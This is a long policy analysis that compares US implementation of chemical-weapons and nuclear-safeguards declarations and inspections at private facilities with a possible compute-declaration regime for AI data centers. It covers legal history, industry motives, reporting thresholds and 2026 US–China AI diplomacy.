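# US treaty declarations and inspections at private facilities as a precedent for computing

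## The two treaties and the computing they are compared with

Two arms-control agreements apply to private American companies as well as the US government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, chemical makers report on their production and admit foreign inspectors. Under the US Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, companies in the civil nuclear industry do something similar. Both agreements require companies to file reports, called declarations, with the US government, which passes the required information to an international body. Some researchers now want a comparable system for the large data centers that train and run artificial intelligence, and these two agreements are the closest thing American law has to a working model.

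### Why weapons inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants

The CWC bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It does not ban toxic chemicals themselves, which would be impractical because industry uses many of them. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now make it in bulk as an ingredient of plastics. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for American companies, explains that the treaty's more than 190 member states remain free to produce, process, consume and trade toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. Whether the treaty allows a chemical therefore depends on its intended use, which nobody can determine by looking at a storage tank.

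The Chemical Weapons Convention extends its checks to civil industry. It lists chemicals of concern in three schedules and adds a broad class of "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", which covers many plants that have never had anything to do with weapons. A plant whose activity exceeds a set quantity declares what it did in the past year and what it expects to do in the next. Inspectors may then visit to verify that the declaration is accurate, that the work is commercial and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals. They also look for undeclared chemicals from Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents and mustard gas.

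The inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the declarations and deals with the companies. BIS also administers the export controls on AI chips, which makes it an obvious candidate to receive declarations about computing if they are ever required.

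### Nuclear checks that the United States did not have to accept

The nuclear system is older and deliberately treats states unequally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, verifies that states do not use civil nuclear material and activities to make weapons. Under its system of safeguards, states account for their nuclear material and file information on their facilities, and the agency checks both through inspections and surveillance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and requires every member except these five to accept safeguards.

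The United States accepted IAEA safeguards voluntarily, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008) explains why. During negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to share the burden, and the bureau describes that commitment as key to winning support for the treaty. The US safeguards agreement, also called the Voluntary Offer, entered into force in 1980. It opens civil nuclear facilities to the IAEA except those of "direct national security significance". The US government decides which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA selects sites from among them.

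Congress took the same view of the later Additional Protocol. In the findings that open the implementing statute, the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, it called American implementation "not required" and "completely voluntary", and hoped that the example would lead other states to sign protocols of their own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants and materials, gives a commercial version of this motive in its *Additional Protocol*, saying that the United States wanted to show other countries that they would lose no business by signing. Although the United States chose to take part, companies that fall within the protocol's scope must report and let inspectors in.

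In 1991, after the Gulf War, the discovery of a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons program showed that existing safeguards could not ensure compliance. They tested whether declared material was where it should be, but gave inspectors little ability to investigate places that a government had not declared. The IAEA and its members responded by writing the Model Additional Protocol, which was meant to let the agency judge whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. It covers whole sites, while earlier agreements covered only facilities. It also covers work that involves no nuclear material, such as fuel-cycle research and the manufacture and trade of certain equipment.

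The American text follows the model almost word for word, with two additions. One reinforces the national security exclusion, the US right to keep activities of direct national security significance out of declarations and inspections. The other provides for managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance without learning secrets by setting agreed limits on the inspection, such as covering a piece of equipment.

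The 1980 agreement covered facilities that the NRC already licensed, whereas the protocol reached manufacturers and laboratories that had no nuclear material or nuclear license. A maker of AI servers would be in roughly the same position as a company that makes parts for enrichment plants. An IAEA visit to an American firm cannot reveal a broken American promise not to build nuclear weapons, because the United States never made one. The CWC places the same obligations on all its members, so OPCW inspectors could in principle find an American violation. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit their own AI development, they would need inspections like the OPCW's, which can find violations by the host country.

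### Three kinds of visit

The two agreements give inspectors different grounds for visiting a site. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected OPCW visit to a declared site. It requires no suspicion, and a plant whose activity is large enough should expect one eventually, even if it has done nothing unusual.

A challenge inspection starts when one CWC member suspects another of a breach and demands that the OPCW inspect a particular place, whether or not it has been declared.

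Complementary access is the IAEA's right, under the Additional Protocol, to visit at short notice to check that declarations are correct and complete or to clear up an inconsistency. The agency has agreed not to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs a specific reason to visit, but that reason can be much weaker than an allegation of cheating. At sites that the NRC licenses, NRC staff accompany the visitors and help to protect classified and proprietary information. At other private sites, BIS generally does this.

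### A large AI data center

An AI data center is a warehouse of specialized chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. The chips, called accelerators, perform very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Each server commonly holds eight of them, and the servers are stacked in racks. The resulting processing capacity is usually called "compute" and is counted in chips or in operations.

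The network that joins the chips matters nearly as much as the chips. Training, which produces a model, can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, so the operator connects them with very fast links. Inference, which answers users' requests, needs far smaller groups of chips that work independently of one another. The same hardware usually does both. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who has proposed a halt to the manufacture of chips that can train frontier models, gives the Stargate facility in Texas as an example in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. He says that its chips trained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and that chips of that kind also serve finished models. As with phosgene, looking at an accelerator does not reveal what its owner intends to do with it.

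Ownership is more complicated in a data center than in a chemical plant. One company may own the land and the building, a second may install and run the machines, and a third may rent them. The largest operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers and rent out much of their capacity. An operator knows how much electricity a tenant draws, how many chips the tenant has rented and how much data crosses the network boundary. It often does not know what the tenant is computing, whereas the manager of a chemical plant generally knows what is in the reactors. The operator's contracts and security design may exist partly to keep it from finding out.

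The test case from here on is an invented computing campus in the United States with 100,000 accelerators. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, close to the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work. A cloud company owns and operates the campus. An AI developer rents 60,000 of the accelerators, ordinary customers (a bank, a hospital group, a few hundred small firms) share 30,000, and a defense agency has the remaining 10,000.

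At full speed the whole campus performs 10^20 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days, if every chip worked without pause. Real runs achieve perhaps a third of peak speed, so the run would probably take about a month, or closer to two if it used only the developer's share of the chips. With chips like the H100, the campus would draw something like 150 megawatts, including cooling. Nobody could hide a load that large from the local utility, but the meter would not show which tenant was training a model.

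### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The comparison with arms control is no longer only academic, because the two countries that lead in AI have begun to discuss its risks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on AI safety after a meeting in May 2026, and officials met in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as the first such dialogue, although the two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024.

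The September summit produced two published texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts otherwise match closely, and under both the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither text mentions declarations or inspections.

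Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave details of the agenda on November 10, saying he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

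Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account was more guarded, referring to human control of the technology but naming no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, in Czech). Trump added that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when negotiations would take place. A day earlier he had told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology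 (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). By November 28, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Proposals from outside government go much further. The best known in 2026 is Plan A, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a joint US–Chinese regime that would track 98.5 percent of AI chips and hold them in audited data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, explains that chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank,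 more cautiously suggests that the United States use the existing dialogue to prepare verification measures.

People who have negotiated with China tend to be skeptical. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, notes that Plan A envisions agreements on compute declarations and a training pause by 2029, and doubts that Beijing would agree. China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise, and a country that believes it is behind has little reason to offer transparency. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial expert dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for the talks. The former officials rated only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software as more likely than not to lead to productive discussion. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals,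 so it shows little beyond the views of one professional circle. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would not attempt an arms-control-style deal and instead recommend a modest exchange of technical practices.

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force between governments requires anyone to declare compute. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, but the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover external auditors, board committees and internal controls on models, not the reporting of chips or computing capacity. The closest measure on the way is an export rule. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* relays a report that Washington plans to require licenses for chips going to foreign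 data centers that could rent computing power to Chinese companies, above a capacity equal to about 750 H100s. The rule would not apply to the invented campus, which is some 133 times that size, because the campus is in the United States.

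## How a treaty came to bind private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposed duties on the US government but none directly on American chemical companies. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment prepared before ratification, explains that the treaty binds governments rather than private individuals and corporations, so each member has to pass a law that turns its treaty promises into obligations for companies. Lawyers call such a treaty "non-self-executing". In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a case about a Mexican prisoner's rights under a consular treaty, the Supreme Court held that a president cannot turn such a treaty into domestic law by ordering compliance, and that Congress has to act. Between April 1997, when the chemical treaty took effect, and October 1998, when Congress passed the statute, an American company could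 probably have turned away an OPCW inspector without breaking any law, even though its refusal would have put the United States in breach of the treaty.

### The chemical treaty took effect before the law was ready

The United States signed the convention on January 13, 1993, in the last days of George H. W. Bush's presidency, and Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2003 report for members of Congress, counts thirteen hearings before four committees. In the 1995–96 Congress, *Senate Executive Report 104-33* from the Committee on Foreign Relations recommended consent to ratification with seven conditions and eleven declarations. Supporters doubted they had the votes, so they postponed the floor debate planned for September 1996.

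A deadline then forced the Senate to decide. The treaty was due to take effect six months after the 65th country ratified it, with or without the United States, and that date turned out to be April 29, 1997. At a hearing two weeks earlier, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, complained that someone had chosen the date to "stampede" the Senate. The publisher Steve Forbes urged senators to ignore the date and renegotiate. Senator John Kerry answered that some seventy countries would meet that day to start organizing the inspections, whether or not Americans took part. On April 24 the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds. Clinton ratified the treaty the next day.

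Companies still had no new duties. The Senate unanimously passed an implementing bill in May 1997. Some supporters of the treaty disliked parts of the bill and hoped to fix them in negotiations with the House. Instead, in October 1998 the House put the Senate's text, unchanged, into a large spending act, and it became the CWC Implementation Act.

According to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the first years of industry inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the act authorizes the government to require the chemical industry and other private entities to submit declarations and give OPCW inspectors access. An executive order of June 25, 1999, made the State Department the "National Authority", the treaty's name for the office that deals with the OPCW. It also gave the Commerce Department the power to write rules and obtain warrants. BIS published its regulations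 on December 30, 1999. The United States sent the OPCW its first industry declarations in March 2000 and completed its first industry inspection that May (BIS, 2006).

Each member had thirty days from the treaty's entry into force to make its initial declaration, so the American industry data were due at the end of May 1997. They arrived about 33 months late. Congress and the executive branch share the blame almost equally, since Congress took nearly 18 months after the treaty took effect to pass the statute and the agencies took about 17 more to produce a declaration. Meanwhile, companies in countries that had declared on time were subject to inspections that American companies avoided. In its 2006 review, BIS complained that late declarations by other governments put compliant countries at a competitive disadvantage, because the OPCW can plan routine inspections only at declared sites.

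### The nuclear protocol waited for the law

With the Additional Protocol, the United States reversed the order and completed the required domestic steps before the protocol entered into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) lists those steps: Senate consent, a statute, an executive order, regulations from four agencies and a presidential certification that the Senate's security conditions had been or would be met. The protocol took effect in January 2009, and the first declaration was due within 180 days of ratification.

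| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | US Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| US signature | January 13, 1993 | June 12, 1998 |
| Senate consent | April 24, 1997 | March 31, 2004 |
| Statute | October 21, 1998 | December 18, 2006 |
| Executive order | June 25, 1999 | February 5, 2008 |
| BIS rules for industry | December 30, 1999 (interim) | July 25, 2008 (proposed) |
| Entry into force | April 29, 1997 | January 6, 2009 |
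| First industry declaration | March 2000 | due by mid-2009 |

This sequence kept the United States out of breach, but it took more than ten and a half years from signature. The difference in speed is probably due partly to how much pressure the Senate was under. The protocol had no date on which other countries would start without the United States, and American companies faced no trade penalty if the Senate delayed.

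Either timetable would be awkward for computing. Chip makers release a new generation of accelerators every year or two, so a reporting threshold fixed at signature could be several generations out of date by the first declaration. If the United States ratified an agreement with China to exchange declarations, and Congress then took three years to pass the statute, China would have an excuse to withhold its own declarations.

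### What the Senate asked for

The resolution of consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention reached the Senate floor with 33 conditions, and senators struck five of them in separate votes. Clinton accepted the remaining 28. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he called the resolution one of "unusual breadth and scope" and promised to implement it. The conditions bind the president but do not change American obligations to other members, because the convention does not allow countries to attach reservations to its articles.

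Several conditions in the U.S. Senate (1997) resolution protect companies. One requires the government to get a warrant if a company refuses an inspection. Another bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. Every January the president must certify that the treaty's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming legitimate chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. If anyone proposes adding a chemical to the schedules, the president must report to the Senate on the likely effect on American industry and consult the Senate before the OPCW's governing council acts.

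The Senate also gave companies some leverage over the OPCW, which employs the inspectors. If an OPCW official deliberately leaks an American company's trade secrets and the company loses money, the president must notify Congress and then has 270 days to certify that the OPCW's Director-General has waived the official's legal immunity. Without that certification, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution to the OPCW until the Director-General grants the waiver or the president certifies a settlement that satisfies the company.

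These protections create a diplomatic problem. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of the convention called parts of the implementing law "treaty-breaking", above all the ban on sending samples abroad and a clause that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. They feared that other governments would adopt similar exemptions. A compute agreement would face the same problem with server logs. Congress would very likely insist that logs from American data centers stay in the United States, and China could then insist that its own logs stay in China. Each side's inspectors would have to analyze the logs in the other's country, probably using the other's equipment.

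### Why the chemical makers agreed

The chemical industry had not always supported arms control. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that part of it made poison gas during the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then, public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had convinced chemical companies that military work could seriously damage their reputations.

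The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical capacity, began supporting a worldwide ban in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not cost them sales. They also thought they would do better by helping to write the rules than by waiting for a finished text, and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad.

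The association then worked hard on the treaty. Senior executives from ten large companies met regularly with US officials to discuss the open issues in the talks. In September 1989 an international conference in Canberra brought the diplomats together with representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. The industry forum that grew out of the conference advised the negotiators in Geneva, and its members helped shape the inspection procedures for commercial plants, including limits on how intrusive a visit could be.

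In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for inspections to cover more plants. The draft concentrated on producers of listed chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The companies proposed that every plant in the world capable of making warfare agents or their ingredients be subject to random inspection, which would spread the burden and make it harder to hide weapons work in an ordinary factory. Negotiators accepted part of the idea. The US government had first favored it, but then worried that such broad coverage would expose sensitive military sites and argued for a narrower definition, which meant less inspection than the companies were prepared to accept.

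*Industry, business support CWC* quotes Fred Webber, the association's president, telling senators in 1997 that his members had helped develop the inspection and record-keeping protocols and put them to "live-fire tests over and over again". The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, field-tested its draft declaration forms and revised them after comments from the association and other companies.

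Some of the government's mock inspections supported the critics' case. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described them at the 1997 hearing. At a rocket propellant plant, soil and water collected outside the buildings revealed classified facts about the propellant. At one of two industrial chemical plants, similar samples revealed the product and some details of how the company made it. Bailey concluded that spying under cover of an inspection would be easy and almost impossible to detect. The chemical plant result supports her view better than the propellant result, because analysts obtained it with a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which OPCW inspectors also use to identify compounds. The propellant result required a combination of several methods, many of which inspectors would not use in a chemical weapons inspection.

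The companies also had a financial reason to support ratification. The convention bars members from transferring Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside it, and a ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with those countries followed in April 2000. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, these restrictions would have applied to American exporters. *Industry strongly supports CWC* reports the association's estimate that $600 million a year was at risk, and Clinton (1997) spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars. In a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*, Webber put the industry's exports at $60 billion, so about 1 percent of them were threatened. Those sales were worth lobbying for in 1997, but they cannot explain why the industry's support began in 1978, about fifteen years before the convention opened for signature.

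Opponents attributed the industry's support to commercial interests. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, linked the association's support to the prospect of increased sales of dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. The association replied that American export controls would remain in place. At the hearing, Forbes argued that large companies cope with regulation more easily than small ones and might benefit from the burden on their competitors. However, the main small-business federation denied opposing the treaty and said its members would probably not be affected.

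Inspections cost companies less than predicted. Sterling Chemicals, a Texas company, told the committee that it would need at least $200,000 to $300,000 to prepare for and complete one inspection. BIS later collected reports from inspected companies and found that an inspection cost about $24,000 on average, 55 percent below its 1999 forecast. There were also fewer sites than expected. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had believed that at least 10,000 American plants made enough unscheduled organic chemicals to come under the treaty, but in early 2006 BIS counted just over 640 declarable sites of all kinds. Congress had helped reduce the number by exempting some by-products and waste streams, partly to spare paper manufacturers.

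### The biological protocol that Washington rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and visits. By 2001 they had a complete draft that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept random visits as well as investigations of suspected breaches. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not support the text even with changes. The negotiations collapsed soon afterward.

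American drug and biotechnology companies had lobbied against the random visits because they feared losing trade secrets. Their fear was reasonable, since biological products are easier to steal than chemical plant designs. A swab may pick up the microbe or cell line used to make a biological product, and whoever has it can grow more.

Trade secrets were only one cause of the rejection, and it is hard to tell how much they mattered. The drug makers' main trade association was on Kerry's 1997 list of groups that supported the chemical treaty, so it did not object to foreign inspectors on principle. Mahley also gave reasons unrelated to industry. He said that the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security at risk, which in practice meant American work on defenses against germ weapons. Officials also worried about existing export controls. Verification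 is harder in biology because a small culture can grow into a dangerous quantity within days or weeks, in equipment that vaccine plants use every day, whereas a chemical arsenal requires tons of material. Any of these concerns might have sunk the draft without pressure from the companies. The companies also had little reason to push for it, because they would not have lost export markets if the United States stayed out, as chemical makers would have if it had stayed out of the chemical treaty.

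A data center has something in common with both chemical plants and drug companies. Inspectors could count its chips and measure its power supply, much as they could measure large physical quantities at a chemical plant. But training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and a thief could copy that file much as he could steal a cell line. AI developers may therefore react to proposed inspections more as the drug companies did than as the chemical makers did. Cloud companies that only rent out the machines have less to lose if the weights are stolen, but their customers would expect them to object to inspections.

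### How far a treaty can extend federal power

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the states keep the rest. Early in the twentieth century, lower federal courts struck down a law protecting migratory birds because they thought it exceeded those powers. The United States then signed a treaty to protect the birds with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a similar law to carry it out. Missouri sued and lost. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a treaty is valid, a law necessary to carry it out is valid too.

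The most serious modern challenge to that rule arose from a prosecution under the CWC Implementation Act. Besides authorizing declarations and inspections, the act made it a federal crime for individuals to use chemical weapons, which it defined broadly enough to include almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm. After Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her friend, she repeatedly spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year sentence.

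All nine justices sided with Bond in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but they disagreed on why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, concluded that the statute did not cover her conduct. He reasoned that courts should not assume Congress meant to turn a local assault into a federal chemical weapons case unless it clearly says so. He pointed out that on the government's reading, a parent who considered killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be a criminal. This approach left *Missouri v. Holland* in place. Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have held that the Constitution did not allow Congress to punish Bond's conduct under this law.

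*Bond* left the statute's provisions on declarations and inspections intact. These apply to commercial plants, which Congress can regulate under its power over interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. Data centers are an even easier case, since the hypothetical campus serves its customers over national networks. Congress could require the campus to declare its chips without any treaty. The lesson of *Bond* is mostly about drafting. If a compute statute defined "accelerator" so loosely that it covered a teenager's gaming computer, it would invite judges to narrow it, and companies would then argue over what it still covered.

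The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government cannot use an international agreement to escape the Bill of Rights, and one of the 28 conditions the Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention restates this limit for that treaty.

### Could a president require compute declarations alone?

Presidents often make international agreements without the Senate's consent. The Constitution would not prevent a president from agreeing with Xi Jinping to exchange figures on computing capacity, and the president could order federal agencies to supply theirs. At the invented campus, this would cover the defense agency's 10,000 accelerators, unless the president excluded them on security grounds. It would give the government no new power over the cloud company, the developer or the ordinary customers. *Medellín* concerned a treaty the Senate had consented to, and an agreement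 made by the president alone would be a weaker basis for giving orders to companies.

In condition 25 of the 1997 resolution, the Senate also declared that it intended to consider agreements that limit American forces or armaments in a "militarily significant" way only as treaties. A separate federal statute also allows such agreements to be approved by an act of Congress. A simple exchange of compute figures should fall outside both rules because it would limit nothing, but a ceiling on training runs that applied to the Pentagon might be covered.

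The president's lawyers would therefore look for an existing statute. For the chemical regulations, the Commerce Department used existing emergency economic powers to restrict chemical imports but relied on the new 1998 act for declarations and inspections, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The emergency powers apply to property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so they might support a demand for information about a Chinese company that rented accelerators at the campus, but not about an American bank that did the same.

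The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must renew periodically, offers more authority. It lets the president require reports and inspect premises as needed to administer the act, and the Commerce Department relied on it for a 2024 proposal on compute reporting. The act's purpose, however, is to keep American industry able to supply the country's defense. A survey of how many accelerators the United States could use in a war fits that purpose well, but reports collected to reassure Beijing do not. The act also restricts disclosure of confidential information that companies submit, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense.

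Two recent lines of Supreme Court decisions make a broad reading of the act riskier. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they still respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted. The "major questions" doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. A form that a few dozen companies file each quarter would probably survive that test, but a rule admitting foreign inspectors to the country's largest data centers probably would not, and a limit on training would be even less likely to survive.

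An inspection system also needs legislation, because only Congress can create new crimes or accept new liabilities on behalf of the Treasury. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment listed what the chemical statute would have to contain, including penalties for violators, protection for companies' confidential data, safeguards against unreasonable searches, and provisions for fair compensation. It also noted that export laws required a license before certain foreigners could inspect an American chemical plant, and that getting one could take up to six months, so Congress would have to make an exception for OPCW inspectors. The same problem would arise at a data center full of export-controlled chips.

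A workable compute agreement would therefore need a statute for everything beyond a domestic survey, but not necessarily a treaty. In 1972 Congress approved the first US–Soviet agreement limiting offensive nuclear missiles by joint resolution, which requires simple majorities in both houses instead of two-thirds of the Senate. A single act could both approve a compute agreement and require companies to comply with it. This would avoid the gap between those two steps that left the chemical declarations almost three years late.

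### What the cloud companies stand to gain

The chemical makers supported a ban on a product that they no longer sold. But computing capacity is central to the business of AI developers and hyperscalers, and they are spending enormous sums to expand it. Declarations alone would be a small burden for these companies, but they would reasonably see them as a first step toward limits, which would reduce what they could sell.

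Some of the chemical companies' other motives might still apply. If the hyperscalers expect regulation anyway, they will want to help design it, and no company wants to look indifferent to catastrophic risk. American companies would also insist that their Chinese rivals face the same inspections, much as the chemical makers pressed in 1991 to have the treaty cover plants outside the West.

The trade penalty would be hard to reproduce for computing. Washington could put pressure on foreign governments and their data centers by refusing to license chip exports to countries that stayed out of a compute agreement. American cloud companies would feel similar pressure only if other countries shut undeclared American providers out of their markets. Much of the world depends on those providers, so the threat would not be very credible. The threat to American chemical companies in 1997 was more credible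 because German or Japanese rivals could plausibly have taken their customers.

So far the companies have offered something much weaker than the chemical makers did. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. No court can enforce it, and no foreign government is a party to it. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest providers of rented computing, did not sign that day. At a site like the invented campus, the tenant that trains the models might have signed while the company that owns the machines had not.

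The accord may still be useful. Outside auditors would learn how to examine an AI company, and the chemical association also began with a voluntary policy, years before anyone had to file a form. But the chemical makers lobbied for rules that would cover their competitors too. An AI company that stays out of the accord breaks no law and saves the cost of the audits.

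## What companies must declare

The chemical regulations consist largely of forms and leave a company little to interpret, whereas the White House accord has no form. The company identifies the chemical, compares the year's quantity with a published threshold, and files if the quantity is higher. BIS has separate rules for each of the three schedules and for unscheduled organic chemicals, with lower thresholds for chemicals that are closer to weapons.

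| Class | Example | Quantity in a year that triggers a declaration | Quantity that allows routine inspection | Due dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Mustard gas | Over 100 grams in total | Same | 200 days before production starts, then February 28 and September 3 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 metric ton (1 or 100 kilograms for the most toxic) | Over ten times the trigger | February 28 and September 3 |
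| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Over 30 metric tons of one chemical | Over 200 metric tons | February 28 and September 3 |
| Unscheduled organics | Acetone | Over 200 metric tons in total, or 30 of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 200 metric tons in total | February 28 |

### How the chemical rules count

Schedule 1 covers the agents themselves and a few ingredients very close to them. Industry has almost no use for these chemicals. *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows a company to make them only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. A company planning to make more than 100 grams a year must file 200 days ahead. According to the BIS handbook, that first filing contains a technical description and a diagram of the facility but no production figures. Anyone who imports or exports any amount must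 notify BIS 45 days in advance, except that tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in diagnostic tests, need only three days' notice.

Schedule 2 lists a few highly toxic chemicals along with chemical weapon ingredients that have modest commercial uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* treats producing, processing and consuming a chemical as separate activities. If a plant makes 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas, and consumes 300 kilograms, it does not have to file a declaration because neither amount exceeds one metric ton.

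Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*, only production counts for the bulk chemicals in Schedule 3, and companies report it as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 metric tons. The requirements are lightest for unscheduled organic chemicals, and companies do not have to forecast next year's output of them. The bureau's *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)* exempts polymers, refinery products, food ingredients and anything made by a biological process.

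Two counting rules matter for the comparison with computing, and one concerns mixtures. A product containing 25 percent thiodiglycol does not count toward the threshold, but if it contains 32 percent, all of its thiodiglycol counts. BIS ignores weak mixtures because they are harder to turn into weapons. Similarly, a compute rule could ignore chips joined by slow links, because they are harder to use together for a large training run.

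The other rule is that a Schedule 2 declaration is due only if a single plant exceeds the threshold by itself, even though a "plant site" can contain several plants. If two plants on the same site each make 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol, no declaration is due, although together they make 1.8 metric tons. This gap does little harm in chemistry, where a second plant is expensive, but it would do much more in computing, where a developer can divide its work between two data centers by changing a rental order.

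### One plant's paperwork

Suppose a plant in Ohio made 12,346 kilograms of thiodiglycol in 2026 and used 700 kilograms of it in its own inks. The plant had to send BIS a forecast for 2026 by September 3, 2025, and must report its actual activity by February 28, 2027. In that report, it rounds production to the nearest 10 kilograms and declares 12,350. It leaves out the 700 kilograms if its consumption also stayed below a metric ton in both 2024 and 2025.

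The forms also cover the plant's production capacity, whether it makes only this chemical, what customers use the chemical for, and whether any went to other American sites. If the company exported 3 metric tons to Germany, it lists the amount and the country. Because production exceeded 10 metric tons, the OPCW may send inspectors.

If the company forecast 12 metric tons for 2027 and then decides to make 15, the increase is more than 20 percent, so it must amend the forecast at least 15 days before the extra production begins. If it stops making thiodiglycol at the end of 2026, it still has to file for 2027 and 2028, because the rule looks back over three calendar years. It enters a zero for each of those years, as it would if it had made 500 kilograms, because a zero on this form covers any amount below the threshold.

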